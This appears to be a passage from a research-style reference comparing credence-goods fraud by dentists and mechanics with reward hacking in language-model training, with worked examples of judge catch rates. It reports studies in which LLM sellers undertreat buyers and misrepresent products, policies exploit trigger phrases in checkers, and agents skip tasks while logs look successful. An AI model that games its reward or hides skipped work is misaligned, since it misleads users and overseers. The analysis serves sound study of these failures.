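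Together, the audits suggest that sellers cheat on whatever the customer seems unable or unlikely to check. The same can happen in training, but through a different mechanism. A taxi driver infers a passenger's ignorance from an accent or a question, whereas training will make a policy's false claims to have run the tests more common if they raise the score, without the policy needing to infer anything. Some drivers charged foreigners correctly, but a policy has no reliable counterpart to their restraint.

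### Repeat customers, ratings and empty appointment books

Garages depend on customers who come back, so a mechanic might treat a possible regular better than a stranger. Henry Schneider tested this in a study published in 2012 by taking a car to garages undercover and varying whether the mechanic could expect further business. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee but did not reduce unnecessary repairs or missed faults. The lack of improvement in repairs fits the laboratory finding that reputation alone did little for the quality of treatment. The lower fee fits the pattern from Athens, since the diagnosis fee is the part of the bill customers can most easily compare between garages.

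Kerschbamer and colleagues found that online ratings helped to identify repair shops that did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. This is surprising because customers can judge whether the staff were friendly and quick, but hardly ever whether the bill was fair. In the 2019 version of their paper, good reviews that Yelp recommended were associated with lower prices, while good reviews it had not recommended were associated with higher ones.

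Qualities that anyone can see may help any weak judge estimate qualities that only an expert can assess, perhaps because careful shops tend to be both polite and honest. But the estimate is only as good as the correlation between the two, and a seller who fakes reviews breaks it. Training a policy against a reward model that relies on such visible signs puts the same kind of pressure on that correlation.

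Some of the variation in cheating had nothing to do with customers. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for those who did not. Gottschalk and colleagues interpret this as dentists filling their spare time. The number of other dentists nearby made no difference. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a study by Rasch and Waibel of 134 German garages, of which 4.5% charged for a repair they had not done. This was more common among garages in financial trouble and less common among those with more competitors within ten kilometers. Financial trouble and spare time have no obvious equivalent for a policy.

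### Honest mistakes and deliberate cheating

An audit records what sellers did, and researchers have to infer why. Some of the 50 dentists may have believed that the patient needed a filling. Gottschalk and colleagues chose a case that their reference dentists considered almost effortless to diagnose, but they accept that they cannot rule out mistakes. Schneider likewise conceded that he could not rule out incompetence among the mechanics in his study. A mechanic may also replace a part early out of caution, to spare the customer a breakdown.

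Habit may also play a part. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment in which 96 car mechanics played the seller's role in the 2011 laboratory market. Misdiagnosis was impossible there, but the mechanics still overtreated more than students did. The difference shrank over later rounds and became insignificant. One explanation is that the mechanics brought a rule of thumb from work, where customers complain about failed repairs but rarely notice unnecessary ones.

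For these reasons, differences between customers are better evidence of intent than the overall rate of unnecessary treatment. A technician's skill does not depend on who pays the bill, so incompetence cannot explain why insured customers paid so much more. In their 2023 study, Kerschbamer and colleagues reduced the problem further by choosing a fault so simple that 98% of repairs succeeded, compared with 75% in Bindra's study, where the fault was harder to find. An audit by Lu, which Gottschalk and colleagues cite, also points to intent, because doctors in Chinese hospitals wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients only when the doctors received a share of the money.

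The dentists' recommendations also varied with how rich the patient looked. In visits where he did not mention the website, they recommended fillings 17 times out of 45 when he dressed as a student and 9 times out of 45 when he wore a suit and an expensive watch. Misread X-rays alone would not produce that difference. Its direction is puzzling, though, because one might expect a richer patient to accept an expensive treatment more readily.

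A dentist who mistakenly believes that a tooth needs filling has no reason to change the recommendation just because another dentist will see the X-ray. The failed warning about a second opinion therefore does not show that second opinions fail to deter dentists who know the filling is unnecessary. Second opinions can also help the patient directly. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, at the prices and error rate in their study, a patient told to have a filling should pay for another checkup if the chance of needing a filling was below 47% before the first visit.

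Laboratory experiments can control how often a diagnosis is wrong. In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) gave some sellers a diagnosis that was always correct and others one that was correct 70% of the time. With the less reliable diagnosis, sellers chose the efficient treatment less often and customers were less willing to trade. Uncertainty might also give sellers an excuse to choose the more profitable treatment, but the economists did not have the data to test this.

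To separate the two causes, developers can give the policy the same prompts before and after training with a reward model. Errors that were already there are probably limits of ability, while errors that became more common are likely related to the reward. Auditors cannot make this comparison because they cannot test the same dentist before and after the dentist learned what was profitable.

There is much less field evidence on undertreatment than on unnecessary work and inflated bills, although its counterpart in text, the wrong or incomplete answer, is often the most harmful failure. Gottschalk and colleagues could not ethically send out a patient who needed treatment and might be refused it, so their study could only detect overtreatment. Researchers can more easily take such risks with cars and computers, and Schneider found that mechanics often missed real faults.

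## Language models as sellers and buyers in the same market

Much of what happened in the 2011 market depended on what sellers cared about, which the economists could only infer from the sellers' choices. When a language model plays the seller, researchers can write the objective into its prompt. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every role in the 2011 game, with four sellers competing for four buyers.

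The instructions called the two sides Player A and Player B and avoided moral language. Some sellers received no objective. The prompt told each of the others to maximize its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximize their combined payoff. Buyers saw all four price lists but not the sellers' objectives.

The costs and values were the same as in the 2011 study, except that a seller without a customer earned nothing instead of 1.6 points. Sellers should therefore accept lower prices, and theory predicts some trade even without verifiability or liability. A market's total income should be 12 points per round in that case and 24 under either rule. If every buyer stays out of the market, total income is 6.4 points.

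### A single round

Erlei and Meub first ran 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and objective. The table shows the average prices of the cheap and the expensive treatment and how many buyers traded.

| Seller's objective | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 5 and 8: no buyers | 4 and 7: all buyers | 8 and 8: all buyers |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7: no buyers | 5 and 9: no buyers | 8 and 8: all buyers |
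| Fairness | 4 and 8: no buyers | 6 and 8: no buyers | 6 and 8: all buyers |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6: nearly all buyers | 2 and 3: all buyers | 2 and 6: all buyers |

Sellers given no objective behaved like those told to maximize their own payoff. When neither rule applied, both groups planned to give every buyer the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Sellers told to care about fairness or total payoff planned almost no cheating, except that the fairness group planned some overtreatment.

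GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions about the game correctly, but as a buyer it did not work out what the prices implied. At prices of 4 and 7 under verifiability, the seller earns 2 points from the cheap treatment and 1 from the expensive one, so a buyer should expect the cheap one. That treatment works half the time, which leaves the buyer 5 − 4 = 1 point on average. Staying out pays 1.6, yet every buyer accepted. At prices of 5 and 9, the markups are equal, and an honest seller would leave the buyer 3 points on average, yet every buyer refused. Refusing happened to be the better choice, because those sellers planned to undertreat anyway.

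The buyers seem to have accepted offers that looked cheap. With neither rule, they also accepted prices of 2 and 6, at which they would have lost a point on average to a selfish seller. They avoided that loss only because the sellers had an objective that the buyers could not see. Fair sellers who posted 6 and 8 under verifiability got no customers, although that was the most common price list among the students in 2011.

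Liability restored trade whatever objective the models were given. Sellers told to maximize total payoff charged much less than other sellers and often lost money. At prices of 2 and 3, they lost 3 points on each major problem they treated properly.

### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition. They left out liability because it had already produced full trade. Sellers cut their prices in the early rounds, and most buyers then traded. In the table, income is the total per market per round. Efficiency, in brackets, is 0% when everyone stays out and 100% at an income of 24.

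| Seller's objective | Neither rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None given:** undertreatment | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| income | 14.6 (47%) | 20.2 (78%) | 8.0 (9%) | 15.2 (50%) |
| **Own payoff:** undertreatment | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| income | 15.2 (50%) | 9.8 (19%) | 9.9 (20%) | 12.6 (35%) |
| **Fairness:** undertreatment | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
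| income | 22.2 (89%) | 21.4 (85%) | 19.6 (75%) | 21.0 (83%) |
| **Total payoff:** undertreatment | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| income | 21.7 (87%) | 21.4 (85%) | 23.5 (95%) | 21.2 (84%) |

The sellers' objective affected undertreatment far more than either institution did. Changing the objective made undertreatment rare where it had been nearly universal. Among sellers without concern for the buyer, undertreatment stayed at 99% or more even with verifiability and reputation together, whereas the same two institutions had cut it from 73% to 36% among the students.

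The incomes in the upper half of the table need more caution. If half of all problems are major and all of these get the cheap treatment, a market can earn at most 12 points per round. Five of the eight incomes exceed this limit, so the buyers in these markets probably drew more minor problems than expected. Luck may therefore explain part of the apparent gain from reputation when sellers had no objective, and part of the apparent loss from verifiability.

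The reported efficiency figures also overstate the models' advantage over people. With neither rule and no reputation, total income was almost the same, at 14.6 points for model sellers without an objective and 14.3 for the students. Erlei and Meub report efficiency of 47% and 13%, mostly because the human figure uses a higher baseline, in which sellers also earn 1.6 points for staying out.

Buyers could have used reputation to avoid sellers who had undertreated them, but did not do so consistently. With neither rule, buyers who could recognize selfish sellers earned 0.87 points per round, about half what they would have earned by staying out, yet they kept trading. A seller with any customers typically had about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human markets, which is consistent with all buyers looking for the lowest price.

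### People on one side of the market

Not every model behaves like GPT-5.1. An earlier paper, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, in one-round markets with the same parameters. When Claude played both sides, every buyer traded under liability and none traded without it. Under verifiability, buyers refused even sellers who posted equal markups and planned to be honest, an offer worth 4 points.

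People trusted each other more than language models did. In Erlei's online markets with human buyers and sellers, about two-thirds of buyers traded when there was neither rule, about the same share did under verifiability, and nearly four-fifths did under liability. Income was 61% of the highest possible with neither rule, 65% under verifiability and 84% under liability. Most sellers were honest, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one buyer.

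Erlei then replaced the human sellers with Claude, which was told to maximize the seller's payoff. With the mix of problems held constant, efficiency fell by 23 percentage points with neither rule and by 27 under verifiability, but did not change significantly under liability. Buyers were worse off in all three cases. Under liability, each group of four buyers earned 3.3 points less and the sellers 6.6 more, so a seller could profit from using the model even where it did not significantly reduce efficiency.

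One version of Claude received records of 300 choices by human buyers. Under verifiability, it posted prices of 4 and 8, which have equal markups, whereas the version without records posted 4 and 7. Significantly more people bought at the higher prices, which suggests that human buyers paid attention to markups. They also knew that this version had seen human data, but that knowledge made no difference under the other rules. Although the model posted the prices an honest seller would, it undertreated every major problem, and its buyers earned less than they would have by staying out of the market.

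### Showing buyers the seller's objective

If the model's objective matters so much, buyers should benefit from seeing it. Erlei tested this by letting human sellers delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude. Most did, and the share who delegated rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when sellers could choose the model's objective. A small majority of those who delegated chose an objective that took the buyer into account, most often total payoff. They did not know that buyers might see this choice, so they weren't using it to attract customers.

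For 610 human buyers, Erlei varied whether the objective was visible. Efficiency in the table is again the share of the highest possible income.

| | Seller chose objective, hidden | Seller chose objective, shown | Always own payoff, hidden | Always own payoff, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither rule:** trade | 66% | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| efficiency | 52% | 74% | 51% | 52% |
| **Verifiability:** trade | 68% | 83% | 71% | 58% |
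| efficiency | 52% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| **Liability:** trade | 76% | 87% | 79% | 76% |
| efficiency | 83% | 94% | 91% | 85% |

Where sellers had chosen different objectives, disclosure raised efficiency by about 20 points without liability. Under liability, the differences were not significant. With neither rule, the share of buyers who went to a model maximizing the seller's payoff fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who went to one maximizing total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Buyers' average income rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points, and sellers' income barely changed. But where every model maximized only the seller's payoff, disclosure mainly drove buyers away.

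The software always showed the true objective. Erlei notes that without enforcement every seller would claim to care about buyers, so buyers could learn nothing from the claim. With neither rule, sellers earned the most (1.9 points) when all the models were selfish and buyers could not see this.

Disclosure has also had weaker effects outside this game. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their opinions shifted by about 13 points out of 100 whether or not a label identified the chatbot as AI. Showing them the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, reduced the shift to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable because they depend on what the operator reports.

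Two other experiments found that warnings had smaller effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot, and warned some of them that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that 61% of people in a shopping experiment chose a book that a chatbot had been told to promote. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 56% still did, which was not a significant difference.

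One likely reason for the contrast is that buyers in Erlei's game had little else to consider. They saw a few prices and an objective, whereas readers in the other studies had to weigh the disclosure against a conversation tailored to them. A reward model that reads two pages of confident diagnosis is closer to the position of those readers.

### From a prompted seller to a trained policy

All the model sellers in these markets were prompted agents in a price game. They were given a correct diagnosis and a stated objective, neither of which a policy gets from training. A developer would want the policy to maximize the total payoff to user and developer, but a judge that can't determine whether the user's problem is solved can't measure that payoff. The stated objective had a large effect in these markets, but that doesn't show that a sentence in a prompt would correct a policy trained on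 a flawed score.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to reward modeling by training sellers on buyers' choices. They had two small models write sales pitches, let 20 simulated buyers choose between pairs of pitches for the same product, and fine-tuned each model on the majority's choices. One model, from the Llama family, then won about 56% of contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.4% or 2.6%, depending on the training method. The other, from the Qwen family, gained at most half a percentage point in sales, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.3% or 1.4%. These rates are small, and the Qwen result makes it doubtful that false claims won the sales. But misrepresentation rose even though both models had been instructed to stay truthful.

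Disclosing the objective would be of limited use to a reward model that compares two answers from the same policy, because the same training shaped both. This resembles the market in which every seller was selfish. Knowing the objective there didn't help buyers choose among the models, though it did give them a reason to leave the market, which a reward model can't do.

The buyers' failure to read incentives may carry over more directly. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 24 tasks, such as picking the best second-hand offer without falling for a scam, along with messages from an adviser. When the adviser was secretly trying to mislead them, the models' success rate fell by 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked, the same models could tell good advice from bad, valuing following the harmful advice at −0.47 and the helpful advice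 at 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A judge may likewise fail to use what it knows about a policy's incentives unless prompted to. Robinson and colleagues found that warning the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points on average, but almost none in the coding tasks, where the models had to choose a safe patch without running it. When the adviser was honest, the same warning lowered success by 16 points, so a judge told to be suspicious may also reject good answers.

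## The market model applied to a reward model: a worked example

A seller in the 2011 market chose a treatment based on what it would earn, and training makes a policy favor answers based on how they score. The two situations are similar enough to put a reward model in the buyer's place and work out what the policy would learn. The calculations below are this reference's own illustration, using the treatment costs from the 2011 study.

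| In the market | In training |
|---|---|
| Seller | Policy |
| Buyer | Judge |
| Price | Reward |
| Cost of a treatment | Penalty that an answer incurs in training |
| Markup | Reward minus penalty |
| Cheap or expensive treatment | Short or long answer |

The match is loosest for the buyer, because in training the user has the problem but the judge gives the reward.

Two penalties on an answer's score can stand in for a seller's costs in the market model. Some developers subtract a penalty for length. At a hundredth of a point per word, a 200-word answer loses 2 points and a 600-word answer loses 6. The other penalty, β log(π/π₀), is for drifting from the starting model, and it depends more on how often the starting model gave an answer than on the work in that answer. With β = 1, a policy that always gives the same answer loses 2 points if the starting model gave it 13.5% of the time and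 6 points if the starting model gave it 0.25% of the time. The examples use a length penalty because it is closer to a mechanic's costs.

Half of the prompts need the long answer. The short answer is enough for the other half, though the long one solves those too. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the user.

### Rewarding the type of answer

Suppose the judge cannot tell whether an answer solves the problem and scores it only by type, giving 6 points to a short answer and 10 to a long one. Either answer leaves the policy 4 points after costs, and equal markups like these should make a seller honest under verifiability.

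If the judge slightly favors length, so that a long answer earns 11 points, a long answer leaves 5 points after the penalty and a short one leaves 4. The policy therefore learns to write long answers every time. On the half of the prompts that need only a short answer, this wastes 4 points, or 2 per prompt on average. (These points are wasted only to the extent that the penalty reflects a real burden, such as the reader's time.) If the judge slightly favors brevity, the policy always writes short answers and leaves half of the problems unsolved. Each unsolved problem loses the user 10 points and saves 4, so the average loss is 3 per prompt.

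More generally, let the short answer cost c₁ and the long one c₂, let h be the share of prompts that need the long one, and let v be the value of a solution. Always writing long answers wastes (1 − h)(c₂ − c₁) per prompt, and always writing short ones loses h(v − (c₂ − c₁)). Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive the same two losses for a seller who always provides one treatment. If a tenth of the prompts need a long answer, a bias toward length wastes 3.6 points per prompt and a bias toward brevity loses 0.6. The two biases do equal harm when 40% of prompts need the long answer.

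Any bias, however small, breaks the tie between equally good answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time has a bias of only 0.2 points. Without a drift penalty, that is enough to make every answer long. When the penalty is set at β = 0.1, the same bias turns an even mix of short and long answers into one with 88% long answers.

### An indifferent policy is not an honest one

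Without any bias, the policy earns 4 points either way. The analogy with the market is weakest here, because the theory assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say that a little guilt about providing the wrong treatment would have the same effect. They need the assumption because without it their model also allows outcomes in which sellers with equal markups deliberately mistreat customers.

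Training has no equivalent of that guilt. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the update strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer nets 4 points, none is above average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks, note that such groups produce no gradient. Without a gradient there is no update, so the policy keeps its initial mix of short and long answers. If the starting model was already good at matching length to need, an uninformative reward does no harm, but it doesn't teach the policy to do better.

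A reward that carries no information about correctness can still change a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which training on random rewards raised a math model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before.

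A developer could try to replace the missing guilt with a bonus of b points whenever the judge thinks the length suits the prompt. If the judge is right with probability a, the right length earns b(2a − 1) more points on average than the wrong one. If markups were exactly equal, a judge that is right 51% of the time would be enough. But with the one-point bias toward length, b(2a − 1) has to exceed 1, so a judge that is right 60% of the time needs a bonus of more than 5 points. When markups are equal, weak information about what the prompt needs or a small bias can change which length the policy chooses.

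### Rewarding a solved problem

Now suppose the judge can tell whether the answer solved the problem. It gives 8 points if the answer did and 0 otherwise, regardless of length. This is equivalent to liability with a uniform price.

| | Short answer nets | Long answer nets |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer is enough | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Long answer is needed | 0 − 2 = −2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

On every prompt, the policy earns 4 points more from the right type of answer than from the wrong one, and the judge doesn't have to know which type the prompt needed. Without the length penalty, both types would net 8 points where a short answer is enough, and the policy would again have no reason to choose the short one.

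Any reward above 4, the difference in cost between the two answers, makes the long answer the better choice where it is needed, so the reward could be lower than 8. At a reward of 5, the long answer nets −1 and the short one −2. A mechanic would turn down that job, but a policy that has to answer would choose the long answer because it loses less. If the policy can decline to answer at no cost, the reward has to exceed 6, the long answer's full cost.

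### When the judge makes mistakes

A weaker judge will miss some failures and reject some good answers. Let q be the share of failed answers that it catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. On a prompt that needs the long answer, the long answer then nets 8(1 − f) − 6 on average and the short one 8(1 − q) − 2. The policy does the needed work only if

8(q − f) ≥ 4, or q − f ≥ 0.5.

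At exactly 0.5 the policy is indifferent again, so the inequality must be strict in training. For a reward of R points, the condition is R(q − f) > c₂ − c₁.

| Failures caught (q) | Good answers failed (f) | q − f | Long answer nets | Short answer nets | Policy learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.2 | −1.2 | Long |
| 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Long |
| 70% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No preference |
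| 95% | 50% | 0.45 | −2.0 | −1.6 | Short |
| 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Short |

The strict judge in the fourth row catches almost every failure, but it fails so many good answers that the extra work doesn't pay.

On a test set with equal numbers of good and failed answers, a judge's accuracy is (1 + q − f)/2, so the condition requires accuracy above 75%. On other test sets, accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its q − f is zero.

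A judge's average catch rate can also hide topics where it catches too few failures to deter skimping. A judge with f = 5% that catches 90% of failures in code and 30% in medical advice catches 60% overall if the two are equally common. That would be enough if the policy treated both topics the same way, but a policy can learn to do the needed work in code, where q − f is 0.85, and skimp on medical advice, where it is 0.25.

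Doubling the reward to 16 lowers the required q − f to 0.25, as does halving the cost difference. The developer can raise the reward without spending anything, but a larger reward makes the length penalty matter less, and that penalty is what prevents padding. Suppose the reward is 8 and the judge catches 60% of inadequate short answers, but wrongly fails 30% of good short answers and 10% of good long ones. Where a short answer is enough, a long one is 20 percentage points more likely to pass, which is worth 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points. Where a long answer is needed, it is 50 percentage points more likely to pass than a short one, which is worth 8 × 0.5 = 4 points. The cost difference must therefore be above 1.6 to prevent padding and below 4 to prevent skimping. If the judge failed good short answers as often as inadequate ones, no length penalty could prevent both.

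In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related condition from the mathematics of training. They also measure a checker's quality by q − f, and they do not penalize long answers, so the policy should improve whenever q exceeds f. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, checked each program with unit tests, and then flipped the results at random at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt.

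| Failures caught (q) | Good answers failed (f) | q − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A checker only slightly worse than chance destroyed the policy's ability, while quite poor checkers still improved it. The two checkers with q − f = 0.3 gave different results, so q − f alone doesn't determine the outcome. Accepting faulty programs did more harm than rejecting good ones. Rad and colleagues expect random errors to slow learning without changing where it ends, but the runs were too short to show whether those with noisy checkers would have caught up.

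Unlike a length penalty, the drift penalty doesn't raise the value that q − f has to exceed. If q is larger than f, the share of wrong answers falls below its starting level but never reaches zero, because the penalty keeps pulling the policy back toward its initial behavior.

### Other differences from a market

Like "cheating", the word "incentive" need not imply any intent in a policy. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a policy has an incentive toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, because types of answer that score above average become more common. Training can therefore strengthen only what the policy already writes occasionally, whereas a mechanic who has never replaced an engine can decide to do it today. If the policy never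 produces an adequate long answer, offering a higher reward for one will not help.

Unlike customers in the theory, a reward model also cannot refuse a bad offer. A policy posts no prices, and the reward model scores whatever it receives. Only the developer can stop the training or change the reward.

The policy makes thousands of attempts against the same judge, whereas each dentist in Zurich saw the undercover patient once. q doesn't stay fixed over so many attempts. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures but passes any answer containing a certain phrase. While the phrase is rare, the judge looks excellent. Once the policy finds the phrase, a short answer containing it nets 8 − 2 = 6 points on every prompt, more than any honest long answer can.

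Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the most important factor is whether the policy can learn to trigger an error, rather than how often the error occurs at first. They describe a controlled study with arithmetic problems. A checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it didn't increase the policy's reward enough. So a developer has to measure q and f on the policy's current answers, and measure them again as the answers change.

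The developer has advantages that no car owner has. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that customers know the seller's costs, which they call "a very strong assumption", but a developer sets the length penalty and can calculate the drift penalty. The developer can also set the rewards and adjust them by trial and error. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a simulated employer tried 21 ways of sharing the proceeds with a trained agent on math problems. After 3,000 rounds it settled on a share close to the one theory recommends. Finally, the developer can examine both the policy and the judge, including how the judge's score responds to small changes in an answer.

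### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the calculations, q is just a number. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, trace mistaken scores to what the evaluator sees and believes. The policy acts in an environment, such as a computer terminal, but the evaluator sees only a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened in each run and compares two runs by their expected value under that belief. Standard training therefore produces the policy whose logs look best to the evaluator.

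Call the true value of a run G and its value in the evaluator's eyes G′. The evaluator overestimates the run by max(0, G′ − G) or underestimates it by max(0, G − G′). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a reference policy, which in their main result is the best possible one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy raises the average overestimate and looks better to the evaluator.
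- *Overjustification*: the policy lowers the average underestimate but is actually worse.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if each situation always produces the same log, a policy that looks best without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best. Deceptive inflation means the evaluator overestimates the policy by more on average. Overjustification means the evaluator underestimates it by less on average, while its true performance is worse.

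Overjustification resembles overtreatment, except that the extra work serves to convince the evaluator. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Deceptive inflation covers both hidden undertreatment and claims of work that was not done.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a software package called NumPy. The log normally shows no message whether the agent installs the package successfully or skips the installation. The agent can also choose a detailed log, which the evaluator dislikes reading. When the evaluator was 90% sure that no message meant success, training produced an agent that skipped the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, training produced an agent that installed the package and wrote the detailed log. The best behavior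 in both cases was to install the package without the detailed log. Because the evaluator couldn't tell a quiet installation from a skipped one, too much trust led to undertreatment and too little led to something like overtreatment.

Lang and colleagues then changed the training to account for the evaluator's beliefs. The agent learned the best behavior in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing those beliefs, which was possible only because the evaluator was simulated. Even with that knowledge, an evaluator's choices sometimes fit several different sets of values, some of which would still favor hiding errors.

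A reward model usually receives the whole answer but may still be unable to evaluate it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to such cases, using the example of an evaluator who reads an entire mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. They propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If a person approves of a robot because its hand seems to hold a ball, training should reward holding the ball rather than the misleading pose. The proposal is still theoretical and depends on a good enough model of the evaluator's beliefs.

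### Reward hacking as a contract problem

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover everything that matters to the parties. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with first describing a reward model as such a contract. On this view, a policy that earns a high score without doing what its developers want (reward hacking) exploits what the contract leaves out.

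*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns the idea into a model of effort. It adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that workers with several tasks neglect the ones that are hard to measure. A policy divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities of an answer. A share λ of its objective comes from the score and the rest from values it has absorbed. If λ is 0.8, a quality that the judge doesn't score gets only a fifth of its true weight, while one that the judge rewards at twice its true weight gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.8 times that weight. The policy therefore puts too little effort into the unscored qualities.

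Developers could use this ratio to predict which qualities a policy will overdo. For many reward models, they can calculate how strongly the score responds to each quality and compare this with how much users care about it. For example, if labelers often prefer a pleasing answer to a correct but unwelcome one, developers would predict flattery. Wang and Huang leave testing such predictions to later work.

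A single score can give the right incentives if it reflects everything that matters, as the flat 8 points for a solved problem did. Wang and Huang therefore go too far when they treat a judge that outputs one score as measuring only one quality, however much it takes into account. The problem with a weaker judge is what it fails to detect. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable policy would begin to put effort into making its answers harder to evaluate, but they present this as a conjecture because the proof is incomplete.

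Agarwal and colleagues start from the economics of crime, in which deterrence requires the expected punishment to exceed the temptation to offend. In their game, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to check. The solver won't cheat if the chance of an audit, times the reward lost when caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. This is the detection condition with f = 0 and the chance of an audit in place of q. If the solver gains 4 points by cheating and loses 8 when caught, the auditor has to check more than half of the answers.

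But the auditor also responds to rewards. Suppose it earns 4 points for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each check and loses 2 more for a false alarm. It then gains from checking, on average, only while fewer than half of the answers are good. As the solver improves, auditing stops being worthwhile, and the solver can again gain by cheating. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under fixed rewards, this game generally has no stable resting point. A reward model that scores every answer with frozen weights doesn't have this problem, but a judge trained alongside the policy might, if its own reward depends on finding faults.

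The proposed remedy is a controller that keeps changing both models' rewards during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, it reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives tested. On a separate coding benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed pass-or-fail reward.

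## Small judges and larger policies: the 2026 story-writing experiment

To measure a judge's catch rate, a developer needs a better evaluator than the judge. Researchers can get one by experimenting on smaller models and using a larger model as the trusted reference. They can then see how training a policy with a weak judge affects quality, and whether a bigger judge would have done better.

### How quality rises and then falls

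*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for such studies. Because human labels cost too much, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold evaluator, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these models and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

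They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but has it write n answers, from which the reward model picks one. Either way, the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curves, let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀), the quantity in the drift penalty, over the policy's answers. The gain in gold score was then

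best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. This β is not the weight of the drift penalty. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then held for up to 60,000.

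Larger reward models had a smaller β. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all of them, so the peak depended only on β. The peak lies where log d = α/β − 1 and has a height of βd, so a small decrease in β can raise it a lot. With made-up values, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the peak moves from a distance of about 10 to about 20 and its height rises from 3.1 to 5.0. β decreased smoothly across all the sizes tested, with no jump where the reward model became larger than the policy.

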